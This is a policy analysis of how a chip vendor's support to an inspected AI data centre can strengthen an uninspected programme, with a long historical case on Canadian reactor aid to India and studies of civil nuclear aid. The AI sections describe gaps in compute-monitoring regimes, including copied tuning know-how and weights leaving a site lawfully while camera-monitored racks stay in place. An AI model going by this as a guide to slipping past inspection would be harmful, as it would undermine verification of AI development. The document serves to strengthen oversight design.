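# Keeping vendor support for monitored AI sites from strengthening unmonitored programmes

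## What indirect capability transfer is and why watching a site does not stop it

Indirect capability transfer is the gain that an uninspected programme makes from a supplier's help to an inspected one, without any controlled item moving between them. Suppose a company buys AI chips under a licence that lets outside inspectors visit its data centre. A training run there is going slowly, so the chip vendor sends an engineer. She finds that the chips on the job are scattered across the building's network and spend much of their time waiting for one another. She regroups them and changes a few settings, which speeds up the run. The customer's staff watch her work, and the next week they make the same changes at another data centre that inspectors don't visit, without moving any of the licensed chips.

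Indirect capability transfer can happen without anyone breaking a rule. There is little public evidence of it from monitored AI sites, so the concern rests mostly on how the technology works and on older cases. India received reactors for inspected power stations and then built uninspected copies of them. The work of Nvidia's engineers with the Chinese developer DeepSeek has raised a similar question about AI.

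*Vendor support* is the help a supplier gives with or after a sale: repair, updates, fault diagnosis, performance tuning, design advice and training. Export-control specialists would class most of it as "intangible transfers of technology", which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation divides into technical data (blueprints, formulae, manuals) and technical assistance (instruction, skills, working knowledge, consulting). A *monitored deployment* is an installation whose use is limited by a licence, contract or agreement and checked by an outside party. An *unmonitored programme* is work by the same organisation, or by others in its country, that no outside party checks. Such work may be entirely legal. A *firewall* here means the set of rules, technical limits and checks meant to stop indirect capability transfer, not the network device.

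Indirect capability transfer differs from diversion, smuggling and theft. In diversion, a licensed item goes to a place or a use that the licence forbids. Smuggling moves an item without a licence, and theft takes it without the owner's consent. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* gives the well-known example of Iran, Pakistan and North Korea, which enrich uranium with centrifuges based on technology acquired illicitly from the European consortium Urenco. Diversion, smuggling and theft usually leave evidence, such as a missing chip or a false invoice, but the only result of indirect transfer may be that someone knows more than before.

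### What inspectors count

The longest-running inspection system for a technology with both civilian and military uses is the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which check that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They depend on the fact that, as Acton explains, the mass of any isotope stays constant outside a reactor, so the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal the uranium-235 in its product and waste. Inspectors take inventories, verify transfers in and out, and look for discrepancies. People compare safeguards to burglar alarms rather than door locks because inspectors can't physically prevent misuse.

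Knowledge cannot be tracked this way, because an engineer who teaches a technique still has it afterwards and the site's books show no loss. The law does not close this gap either. As the Acronym Institute has pointed out, the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the IAEA to verify that a state refrains from receiving help with making weapons.

Proposals for inspecting AI mostly track chips the way nuclear inspectors track uranium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to make sure none leave. It also describes "compute accounting", in which the site records what its chips did and inspectors check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds checks of the building's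 design for hidden rooms, and satellite images to find undeclared sites.

These measures could expose a secret data centre, but an unmonitored programme may also operate openly and fall outside the agreement. Nuclear inspectors have worked under such arrangements for decades. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, "item-specific" safeguards cover facilities acquired by trade rather than all of each country's nuclear activities.

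### Why tuning can stand in for chips

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and researchers most often use Nvidia's H100 as the standard for comparison. Training a language model means running batches of text through it, split into word fragments called tokens, and adjusting the model's weights after each batch. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Large training jobs run on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. Each chip runs *kernels*, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers.

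Chips rarely do as much useful arithmetic as they could. The usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as

MFU = (tokens processed per second × operations per token) ÷ peak operations per second.

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which calculates the corrections to the weights, takes about four. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 420 billion operations per token, and a chip with a peak speed of 1,000 trillion operations a second could process at most about 2,400 tokens a second. At 20% utilisation it processes about 480 tokens a second, and at 40% about 950, as many as two chips at 20%.

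The *Guide* suggests aiming for more than 40%. The engineers behind the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reached 21% in pretraining, the main phase of training, and that was after optimisation. (Differences in model design and in what people count make such figures only loosely comparable.)

Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, give a cleaner measurement because they held the hardware fixed. They trained a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, on 128 H100s using successive versions of Nvidia's software. Between the January and December 2024 versions, utilisation rose from 34% to 54%, which they put at 57% more throughput, so the 128 chips in effect did the work of about 200. They credit Nvidia engineers who wrote better kernels and better code for communication between chips. However, the tests ran on Nvidia's own cluster, where conditions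 are presumably good, and a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights, sped up only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025. Nvidia claims a 1.5-fold gain in six months for its newer GB300 system, again from software alone.

The larger a kernel's share of a job's running time, the more the job gains from speeding it up. *AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) calculates this gain with Amdahl's law. If a kernel takes a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. Making a kernel 1.5 times as fast speeds up the job by 25% if the kernel takes 60% of the running time, but by less than 2% if it takes 5%. Knowing which kernels to speed up is therefore a large part of the skill. Jaber and Jaber, whose company built an automated tool for this work, describe the skill as scarce and say that a single fast matrix-multiplication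 kernel may take an expert weeks.

### Five ways out of a monitored site

Vendor support for a monitored site can reach an unmonitored programme through people, diagnostic methods, software and settings, the resources it frees up, or the site's products.

People are the oldest route for indirect transfer. Much of what a good engineer knows is tacit, meaning she can use it but not fully write it down. *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, an article on the CIA's website, argues that nobody acquires such experience by reading a scientific paper; it takes training and time. This makes in-person support valuable to the customer, but it also makes the skill hard to carry elsewhere. Stewart (2016), in *Examining intangible controls*, stresses that tacit knowledge is specific to its context, so a new application generally requires more trial and error. He gives the example of Chinese carbon fibre producers,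 who bought foreign equipment and firms and hired consultants but, when he wrote, could still make at most small batches of anything beyond the most common industrial grades.

South Africa's experience suggests the opposite. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* recounts how South African scientists learned to run a nuclear programme in European and American laboratories, mostly on peaceful technology. The country went on to build nuclear weapons, though that sequence alone does not show how much the training contributed. Two clusters of the same AI chips are far more alike than a power programme and a bomb programme, so more of the skill would probably transfer between them, but this is an inference. A chip count does not cover staff, so it stays the same when an employee changes jobs.

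A method of diagnosis can be worth more than any one repair. An engineer who times each part of a training step and works on the slowest has also shown how to approach the next slow run, even on another maker's hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a team using this method on Huawei's Ascend chips while giving further training to DeepSeek-V4 models. The team timed the kernels and separated those that were slow in themselves from long chains of tiny ones that wasted time starting up. It then set about tuning the slow kernels and merging the chains into new kernels written for Ascend. The example shows how widely the method applies and is not evidence of a leak.

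Practising such methods takes little equipment. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than the capacity of eight H100s to develop, which he regards as effectively undetectable. Other ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, or help only at scale. A large monitored site is a good place to learn about those ideas, through runs that the inspectors have approved. Scher thinks progress through algorithms and data would continue if governments controlled only computing power. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore combines chip monitoring with restrictions on research.

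Software and settings can be copied without any teaching. A kernel is a file, and a good configuration may fit on a page. According to the *Guide*, assigning a job to machines at random on a 512-GPU cluster can slow it two- to threefold, and the fix is to instruct the scheduling software to use neighbouring machines. Anyone who has seen that instruction can type it again elsewhere. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* reports Nvidia's claim that more than 90% of 38 improvements it found while tuning one model also apply to other models. The claim is second-hand and concerns running a finished model, not training one. A fix that suits another model may also still need work at another site. Counting hardware does not detect copying, because the original stays where it was. Suppliers can sometimes provide equipment without revealing how it works. Urenco's centrifuges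 run in the United States and France under what Acton calls a "black box" arrangement, which keeps the operators from learning classified design details.

With *resource release*, vendor support frees engineers or chips that the unmonitored programme can then use, even though it learns and copies nothing. If the vendor's engineers keep the monitored site running, the customer's own engineers have time for other work. If tuning lets that site do a quarter more work, it can take over civilian jobs that used to run on unmonitored chips, freeing those chips. An inspector would find a data centre full of permitted work and would correctly report that.

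Finally, the most important thing a monitored site produces is a trained model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Taking weights off the site is diversion or theft if the licence forbids it, but if the licence covers only the chips, the weights can leave lawfully while the cameras show every rack in place. They are also very hard to recall, since Barnett argues that a state could probably never prove to others that it had deleted every copy of a model.

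### How a leak can outgrow the help

A small calculation shows why the size of the unmonitored programme matters so much. All four numbers are invented.

- M = 10,000 chips at the monitored site
- U = 40,000 comparable chips in the unmonitored programme
- g = 25%, the extra work per chip that the vendor's tuning yields
- t = 60%, the share of that gain that carries over to the unmonitored chips

The monitored site gains g × M, or 2,500 chips' worth of work. The unmonitored programme gains t × g × U, or 6,000, which is more than twice as much, even though the vendor set out to help the monitored site.

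The leak exceeds the intended benefit when t × g × U is greater than g × M. The g cancels, leaving t > M/U, which is 25% here, so the ratio of leak to benefit does not depend on how good the fix is. If the unmonitored programme had only 5,000 chips, M/U would be 2, and even a perfect copy of the fix could not make the leak larger than the benefit. The least certain of the four numbers is t. Identical chips and software would raise it, while a switch to another maker's chips would lower it, as would the role of context that Stewart describes.

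The model includes only tuning know-how, so freed resources and exported weights would add to the total. It also doesn't subtract the improvement that the unmonitored programme's engineers could have made without help. If they could have found 80% of it, the vendor's contribution would fall from the equivalent of 6,000 chips to 1,200.

AI systems may be raising that share. *JustGoal* (2026) reports that current frontier models, given a goal and no kernel-specific expertise, wrote kernels that beat human-maintained ones on a range of operations. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports verified speed-ups from a frontier model on 22 of 56 test problems. But on transformers, the design behind most language models, 80–86% of the running time already goes into well-tuned library kernels, and the paper puts the realistic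 gain for the whole job at roughly 1%. The best model with openly available weights produced only three speed-ups, so a programme without access to frontier models would gain even less. This limit applies to newly written kernels, not to the placement of jobs or the traffic between chips, which the engineer fixed in the opening example and which are a more plausible source of a 25% gain.

The calculation also leaves out timing. Suppose the unmonitored programme would have found the whole fix by itself in six months. Then the leak is worth 6,000 chips for half a year, or 3,000 chip-years, and only 1,500 if staff need three months to adapt the fix to their own site. But the monitored site's engineers might also have solved the problem within six months, which would cut the intended benefit to 1,250 chip-years. Allowing for self-discovery therefore reduces both figures but does not necessarily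 change which is larger.

How much a few months matter depends on how fast everyone else is progressing. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls about threefold each year, so a job that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. A 25% gain equals about ten weeks of general progress at the threefold rate and under three weeks at the sixtyfold rate. One visit from one engineer therefore helps only modestly, even if the programme is very large. A support contract that brings a new improvement every few months helps more, because the unmonitored programme can collect the next improvement before the last has lost its value.

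## India's reactors: inspected power stations and uninspected copies

Canada supplied India with two reactor designs. India used the first, a research reactor named Cirus, to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The second, a power reactor, was built in Rajasthan under international inspection, and India then built similar reactors near Madras (now Chennai) without inspection. Madras is a closer match for indirect capability transfer than the more notorious Cirus, because India used knowledge from the inspected project at uninspected sites while the supplied equipment stayed in place. A US–India agreement of 2005 to 2008 later raised the separate concern that importing fuel for inspected reactors would leave India more of its own uranium for weapons.

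### Cirus and the 1974 test

Reactors that run on uranium inevitably make plutonium. Uranium-238, the most common form of uranium, absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which chemists can separate from the used fuel by reprocessing. Fuel that stays in the reactor for long also accumulates other forms of plutonium that bomb designers don't want. An operator who wants weapons-grade plutonium therefore removes the fuel early, which at a power station would waste most of the fuel's energy.

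On 28 April 1956, Canada agreed to provide India with the Cirus reactor as foreign aid. According to the summary in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), India provided the site, labour and local materials, while Canada covered the outside costs of design, manufacture and supervision. *Exporting Disaster*, a 1996 report by critics of Canada's reactor sales, puts the total cost at about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million. The United States supplied the heavy water, almost twenty tonnes according to the historian Robert Anderson in *Slow Release*. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium and its owner needs no enrichment plant. Cirus started up in July 1960.

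The agreement also promised training, and Canadian experts for construction and initial operation. Anderson describes many Indian physicists and engineers training through Chalk River, Canada's nuclear laboratory in Ontario, until Canada ended the cooperation after the test. About sixty scientists and engineers worked on the test, but Anderson doesn't trace how many of them had trained in Canada. His account therefore shows that the training was substantial, but not how much it helped with the bomb rather than the reactor.

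India promised to use Cirus only for peaceful purposes, but the promise predated IAEA safeguards (Arms Control Wonk, 2005) and gave outsiders little power to check. Canadians could visit the reactor, but the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, calls the safeguards minimal and notes that they left India wide scope to make plutonium for explosives. In 1964 US intelligence analysts noticed that India was changing the reactor's fuel every six months, an interval they considered too short for ordinary research and ideal for weapons-grade plutonium, according to Business Insider India. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022) reports that Canadian inspectors who visited in June 1968 were unsettled by the reactor's data.

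The two sides also disagreed about what India had promised. In 1970 the United States told India that it would not count any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose, as a peaceful use of plutonium from Cirus. On the day of India's test, Schneider (1974) acknowledged in a US diplomatic cable, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, that India rejected that reading. India called the test a peaceful explosion, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2006), it has since admitted that it was testing a weapon design.

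Two weeks after the test, the US embassy in Ottawa reported in a cable that Canadian officials guessed Cirus had made between 50 and 100 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium (US State Department, 1974). The embassy also found that no Canadian agency had organised a full review of what its own people had seen in India. One senior official at Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state company that designed the reactors, recalled overhearing a researcher at the Indian laboratory, years earlier, discussing the conductivity of fine gold wire with someone from the defence ministry. A supplier's engineers may notice things that a formal inspection misses, but their observations are of little use if nobody asks for them until after a test.

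### Rajasthan and its copies at Madras

In December 1963 Canada and India agreed to build a power station in Rajasthan, on terms reproduced in IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement Between the Agency, Canada and India* (1974). The station would use a CANDU, a Canadian type of reactor that uses uranium and heavy water. AECL would provide the design, with detailed drawings and specifications, for everything up to and including the steam-raising equipment. India would build the station and design the rest, including its layout, generators, cooling water system and buildings. A supplementary agreement in 1966 added a second reactor.

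Besides the drawings, the two governments agreed to keep exchanging information on the design, construction and operation of Rajasthan and of Douglas Point, the Ontario station on which AECL had modelled it. Douglas Point entered service in January 1967, according to *Exporting Disaster*, so Indian engineers could follow its early operation while building their own version. In this report's terms, Canada sold India a reactor with ten years of vendor support.

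One article of the agreement combined support with inspection. It required technical representatives of the two governments to stay in close contact, both to exchange operating experience and to make sure that each side was keeping its promises, so the same visit could serve both purposes. The 1966 procedures barred inspectors from operating equipment or directing the station's staff, but that rule protected the running of the plant and did not limit what AECL taught.

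The IAEA took over the inspections on 30 September 1971. Its opening inventory for Rajasthan lists 3,418 fuel bundles holding 45,703.643 kilograms of uranium, with a note that two of the bundles had gone to India's main atomic research centre. India undertook to use "the nuclear material used or produced" at the station only for peaceful purposes. That wording did not cover AECL's drawings or the experience of the people who had built the station.

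The Hindu describes the first Rajasthan reactor as the prototype for India's own heavy-water power reactors. India started the next ones, at Madras, before Canada left. A 1969 report by the Parliament of India already includes a breakdown of spending on the Madras project, so Canadian help to the inspected Rajasthan station overlapped with Indian work on the uninspected Madras station by about five years.

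Canada suspended its assistance within four days of the test in May 1974. The Hindu reports that construction of the second Rajasthan reactor had just begun, and India had to finish it without Canada. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India* dates that reactor to November 1980, the first Madras reactor to July 1983 and the second to September 1985. It lists all three as the same horizontal pressure-tube type, at 187 to 205 megawatts. Reactors of nearly the same size followed at Narora and Kakrapar between 1989 and 1995.

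The uninspected copies drew mostly on the nuclear half of the station (the core, the tubes that hold the fuel and the steam-raising equipment) and on experience of building and running it. India had designed the other half of Rajasthan itself. It was also well on the way to making its own fuel, since 1,582 of the 3,418 bundles in the 1971 inventory were Indian. After 1974 it had to make, or find elsewhere, the components and heavy water it had expected to buy from Canada, and to solve construction and operating problems without AECL's advice.

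The Soviet Union began supplying India with fuel and equipment after Canada stopped, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), but it was careful to sell only technology under safeguards.

The dates give only a rough idea of how much Canadian help sped up Madras. India completed the second Rajasthan reactor six and a half years after Canada left, which is not slow for a nuclear power station and suggests that its engineers already had most of what they needed. But India had trained nuclear scientists before 1963 and might eventually have designed a heavy-water power reactor of its own, so Canada saved it at most the years that would have taken. Public sources don't establish whether any plutonium from Madras went into weapons. The documented gain is two power reactors that could make weapons material and that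 nobody outside India could inspect.

In the June 1974 cable, Canadian officials who had repeatedly inspected the Canadian-assisted sites said privately that they believed Rajasthan itself had added to India's stock of weapons-grade material. They knew of at least "several" fuel bundles that had been removed after yielding well under 600 megawatt-days of heat per tonne, when a power station would normally aim for several thousand. A CANDU reactor can change fuel while running, so removing some early does not require a shutdown. AECL's president had said publicly that the test material could not have come from Rajasthan. The two claims could both be true, since the officials were talking about India's total stock rather than the device it exploded. Nobody proved the allegation. If true, it would be a case of misuse at a monitored site, which is a problem for inspectors rather than a firewall.

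Stopping support also had drawbacks. In the 1990s specialists feared that the pressure tubes at Rajasthan might rupture. The Canadian utility Ontario Hydro offered to repair them for about $500 million, but disputes over non-proliferation policy held up the work, according to Business Standard's *Row Over N-Policy Stalls Repair Of Rajasthan Reactors*. Withholding the repair left an inspected station less safe. It also could not undo what India had already learned, so a supplier that wants to limit transfer has much more influence before it teaches than after. The refusal even gave Indian engineers a reason to master the repair themselves, and a technique for replacing tubes at Rajasthan would presumably work at Madras too.

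### A rule against copying

Canada could have asked India to promise that any reactor based on the Rajasthan design would be open to inspection. Suppliers wrote a similar rule after India's 1974 nuclear test, but it did not cover reactors.

In January 1978 fifteen governments, members of what became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, told the IAEA that they would follow common export guidelines, reproduced in IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978). Paragraph 6 covers plants that enrich uranium, reprocess used fuel or produce heavy water. Before transferring such a plant, or the technology or a major critical component for one, the supplier should obtain a promise that IAEA safeguards will apply to "any facilities of the same type" that the recipient builds during an agreed period.

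An annex makes the promise workable by defining its terms:

- **Same type.** A plant counts if it uses the same basic process. If a supplier transfers a gas-centrifuge enrichment plant, every other gas-centrifuge plant in the country is of the same type, however different its details.
- **Agreed period.** The rule catches any such plant that starts operating within at least 20 years of the first operation of the transferred plant, or of a plant of the same type built after the transfer.
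- **Presumption.** During that period there is a "conclusive presumption" that a plant of the same type uses the transferred technology.

A supplier who suspects copying normally has to show that knowledge moved from one building to another, but the presumption in paragraph 6 removes that burden. An inspector needs to establish only what process the new plant uses and when it started, both of which are far easier to observe. Because the presumption is conclusive, the recipient can't rebut it by arguing that its engineers worked everything out themselves. After the period ends, the presumption no longer applies, but the recipient or the supplier may still identify a plant as using transferred technology. Safeguards already in place continue.

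A drawback of the rule is that it can cover honest independent work. A country that buys one centrifuge plant and then invents a better centrifuge must open both to inspection. That seems reasonable for enrichment, which few countries need to do at all. It would be harder to win support for such a rule for a technology with thousands of ordinary users, where "the same type" could cover most of an industry.

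Paragraph 6 as written would not have covered the Madras reactors, because it does not apply to reactors. It would have covered them if the suppliers had included reactors and India had accepted the condition in 1963. The first Rajasthan reactor began operating in the early 1970s, so a 20-year period would have run into the early 1990s, covering both Madras reactors with years to spare. But India might have refused the condition and looked for another supplier or built more slowly on its own.

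The second gap, which matters more for vendor support, is in the definition of technology. The 1978 text defines it as "technical data in physical form" that the supplying country designates as important, and excludes anything public. Drawings and manuals qualify, but an engineer who spends months explaining why a plant keeps failing hands over no physical data. Another clause counts know-how only when it comes with a significant share of the plant's essential items, so coaching alone would probably not trigger the promise.

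The public record of the rule consists mostly of official texts and statements. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland said at the outset that they lacked the laws to apply the technology provisions fully. The texts kept by the Federation of American Scientists show that the first revision of the guidelines retained the promise about facilities of the same type, and the second retained the table of processes. A much later revision, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers*, calls for assurances against explosive use when suppliers transfer "items or related technology", where the corresponding paragraph in 1978 mentioned only items. Public examples of a supplier invoking the presumption against a plant that the recipient called its own are hard to find, so there is little basis for judging how well the rule works in a dispute.

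Some governments wanted a broader remedy. In 1978 the Soviet Union argued that a country without nuclear weapons should accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities before it received any listed item. Under this "full-scope" condition, inspectors do not need to establish whether a plant is a copy, because they may visit it wherever its design came from. Suppliers later adopted the condition as their general rule. India refused to accept it and was largely excluded from the nuclear trade for years as a result.

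### Imported uranium and weapons

In July 2005 the United States and India announced plans to reopen civilian nuclear trade. In March 2006 India presented a plan to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones. It would put 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, under safeguards and keep eight outside, including the two Madras reactors. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the full-scope condition in 2008, which allowed the agreement to go ahead.

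Critics worried more about the deal freeing India's own resources for weapons than about diversion. Kimball (2006), in *Impact Of The U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal On India's Fissile Production Capacity*, argued that foreign fuel for the inspected reactors would let India use more of its own uranium to make weapons material. In the Belfer Center's *The India-US Nuclear Deal*, a set of slides, the physicist R. Rajaraman went further, writing that India might be able to devote all its domestic ore to military purposes. Mian, Nayyar and colleagues (2006), in *Fissile Materials in South Asia*, which Rajaraman co-wrote, examined the related concern that the separation plan could let India rapidly expand its capacity to make weapons material.

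The mechanism is simple bookkeeping. Suppose India mines D tonnes of uranium in a year, its inspected reactors need C tonnes, and it imports I tonnes for them. The amount left for uninspected use is

D − C + I.

In an example with invented figures, India mines 300 tonnes of uranium and its inspected reactors need 200, which leaves 100 for the uninspected programme. If India imports the 200 instead, all 300 mined tonnes are left, even though every imported tonne goes where the licence requires. But if the uninspected programme needs only 80 tonnes, it already had enough, and the imports make no difference to it. Imports therefore help the weapons programme only if uranium is what limits it.

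The Carnegie Endowment's *Atoms for War* (2006) estimates how many tonnes of natural uranium India's reactors would need over their remaining lives, assuming the eight uninspected power reactors use a quarter of their cores to make weapons-grade plutonium. The rows below for those eight reactors and for all other reactors are differences between its totals.

| Use over remaining lifetimes | Natural uranium (tonnes) |
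|---|---|
| Two research reactors making weapons plutonium | 938–1,088 |
| Eight uninspected power reactors | 19,965–29,124 |
| Subtotal, uninspected | 20,903–30,212 |
| All other reactors | 5,478 |
| Total, all Indian reactors | 26,381–35,690 |

Imports could free up roughly 5,478 tonnes if foreign suppliers met the other reactors' entire need. That is five to six times the fuel that the two research reactors dedicated to weapons need over their lifetimes.

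The Carnegie Endowment estimates that running the eight reactors in this way would yield 12,135 to 13,370 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium, or about half a kilogram per tonne of uranium. That would be enough for 2,023 to 2,228 weapons at six kilograms each. At the same rate, 5,478 tonnes of uranium would yield about 2,700 kilograms, enough for about 450 weapons. This is an upper limit on what the freed uranium might allow, not a forecast, because India would also need the reactor and reprocessing capacity to use it and a reason to want an arsenal far larger than the one it had.

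The same figures are also the best evidence against the critics' argument. By these estimates, the eight uninspected reactors could yield material for more than 2,000 weapons without using any of the released 5,478 tonnes. If India could mine enough to fuel them, then policy, cost or plant capacity must have limited its production of weapons material, and imports would mainly help generate electricity.

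Remarks by officials at the time complicate that reply. In July 2005 an Indian official described as close to the prime minister told the BBC that India had been desperate, with only enough fuel to last until the end of 2006. Rediff repeats the comment. The official was explaining why India needed the agreement for its power stations, and so had some reason to stress the shortage. But if the shortage was real, India lacked uranium it could deliver to its reactors, however much ore it had in the ground, and every tonne used for electricity was unavailable for anything else. Lifetime totals don't measure that kind of shortage, which is when imports free the most domestic uranium for other uses.

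American officials presented nuclear cooperation as part of a larger partnership. The Arms Control Association quotes one who said that the goal was to help India become a major world power, and that Washington understood the military implications. The official was defending the strategy and did not address the uranium calculations. Kimball wanted India to stop making fissile material for weapons, because otherwise the agreement would let it continue production and perhaps speed it up.

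Safeguards on the reactors that run on imported fuel can't show which side was right. That would take figures from India's mines and from the eight reactors outside inspection.

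## Civil nuclear aid across many countries: does it spread weapons, and how is it policed?

India built a bomb after accepting civil nuclear help, but dozens of other countries that accepted similar help never tried to. Political scientists have compared these countries statistically to test whether civil help makes weapons more likely. They disagree, partly because some count cooperation agreements while others count power stations, and partly because very few countries have ever started a weapons programme. Supplier governments regulate the help anyway, and since the 1990s international inspectors have looked well beyond the sites a country declares.

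### Agreements and power stations

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, compiled more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that most people consider harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and Fuhrmann concluded that no such assistance is "proliferation-proof".

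If Fuhrmann is right, the risk extends to ordinary vendor support. But some cooperation agreements lead to little actual cooperation. Miller pointed out in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor.

The journal that published Fuhrmann's article later printed four responses and his reply in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). In his book *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig blamed the spread of weapons on "sensitive" assistance, such as reprocessing technology, rather than on civil cooperation in general. Philipp Bleek found support for neither theory. Hymans (2011) reports in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* that some of Bleek's models even linked civil help to a *lower* chance of acquiring weapons. Bleek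 didn't believe that help could have that effect and suspected that he had left out a variable.

Miller studied power stations instead of agreements. For each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether it had a power reactor and whether it began pursuing nuclear weapons the following year. "Pursuing" meant taking a serious step, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use. The first two columns of figures below are Miller's, and the third is their product.

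| Situation | Country-years | Yearly chance of starting | Implied number of starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| One operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

Countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme than countries without one. Countries with a reactor either working or under construction were two and a half times as likely to start a programme in a given year as countries with neither. But that figure is based on four programme starts, and a difference of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

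One of the doubtful cases is Iran, which began building a power reactor in 1975 but had suspended the work by the time it started its weapons programme. In Miller's simplest statistical model, countries with a reactor operating or under construction have about 2.7 times other countries' odds of starting a weapons programme. Without Iran, the ratio drops to about 2.1 and the result is no longer close to statistical significance.

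Wealth and industry complicate the comparison further, because a country that can build a power station is also better able to build a bomb. When Miller allowed for income and industrial capacity, the odds ratio fell to 1.4, while the ratio for industrial capacity was 7.24. If a country has a 0.2% chance of starting a weapons programme in any year, raising its yearly odds by 40% increases its chance over thirty years from 5.8% to 8.1%. That increase would be worrying if it were real, but Miller's data can't distinguish it from zero.

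Miller ran nine main models, using three measures of nuclear power and three sets of controls. In seven, nuclear power was associated with slightly lower odds of pursuing weapons, but none of the nine results was significant at the usual 95% level. He acknowledges that a real effect would be hard to detect because there have been so few weapons programmes, but argues that the conventional view predicts a large effect, so small, mostly negative estimates count against it.

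The evidence on which countries succeed is even thinner. Of nine countries that pursued weapons alongside a nuclear power programme, four acquired them, compared with three of the eight that had no power programme. North Korea is counted among the eight, but it is hard to classify because an international consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there. Moving it to the first group changes the success rates to 50% and about 29%. This wider gap depends on a single country, so it supports the conventional view less strongly than it appears to.

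Miller accepts that civil nuclear programmes increase a country's technical capacity, but argues that their political effects make weapons harder to develop. Foreign intelligence agencies can watch a power programme's reactors, purchases and scientists. Suppliers can also withhold fuel or equipment, which most countries with nuclear power get from abroad. His statistics could therefore show no overall effect even if a great deal of know-how had passed from power stations into weapons work. This is the main limitation of the whole literature for someone who wants to know whether civil help reaches weapons programmes, rather than whether it results in bombs.

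### Which came first, the help or the ambition?

States may seek civil nuclear help because they already want weapons. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors after starting weapons programmes. A researcher who ignored the dates would count all five as evidence that nuclear power leads to weapons. Of the 17 countries that pursued weapons between 1954 and 2009, Miller finds only five that had begun a power programme first: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. (The table implies 15 starts, presumably because of gaps in the data or the way he lagged it.) Of those five, only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and scholars dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

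Miller's one-year lag removes the clearest cases of reversed cause and effect, but not all of them. A government that wants to keep the option of a bomb open may sign a cooperation agreement ten years before it makes any formal decision. The agreement would then come first in the data, although the ambition came before it. In that case the help would not have created the wish for weapons, but it could still be harmful, because the government may have sought it to make weapons easier to build.

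Suppliers also choose whom to help. If they turned away countries they suspected of wanting weapons, most help would go to countries that were never going to build any, and the statistics would understate the danger. Such selection could explain Bleek's puzzling result. However, Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that suppliers mostly used nuclear help to strengthen ties with allies, democracies and the enemies of their enemies, and found very little evidence that non-proliferation norms guided them. Favouring allies could still distort the results, because a country protected by a nuclear-armed ally has less need for its own bomb.

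The choice of control variables can also affect the result. If foreign training gives a country more nuclear engineers, and those engineers make a weapons programme more likely, then comparing only countries with equal numbers of engineers removes the effect the study was supposed to measure. Statisticians call this post-treatment bias. To avoid it, Miller left cooperation agreements, sensitive assistance and measures of nuclear expertise out of his main models. This should have made a link between power programmes and weapons easier to find, but he still didn't find a clear one.

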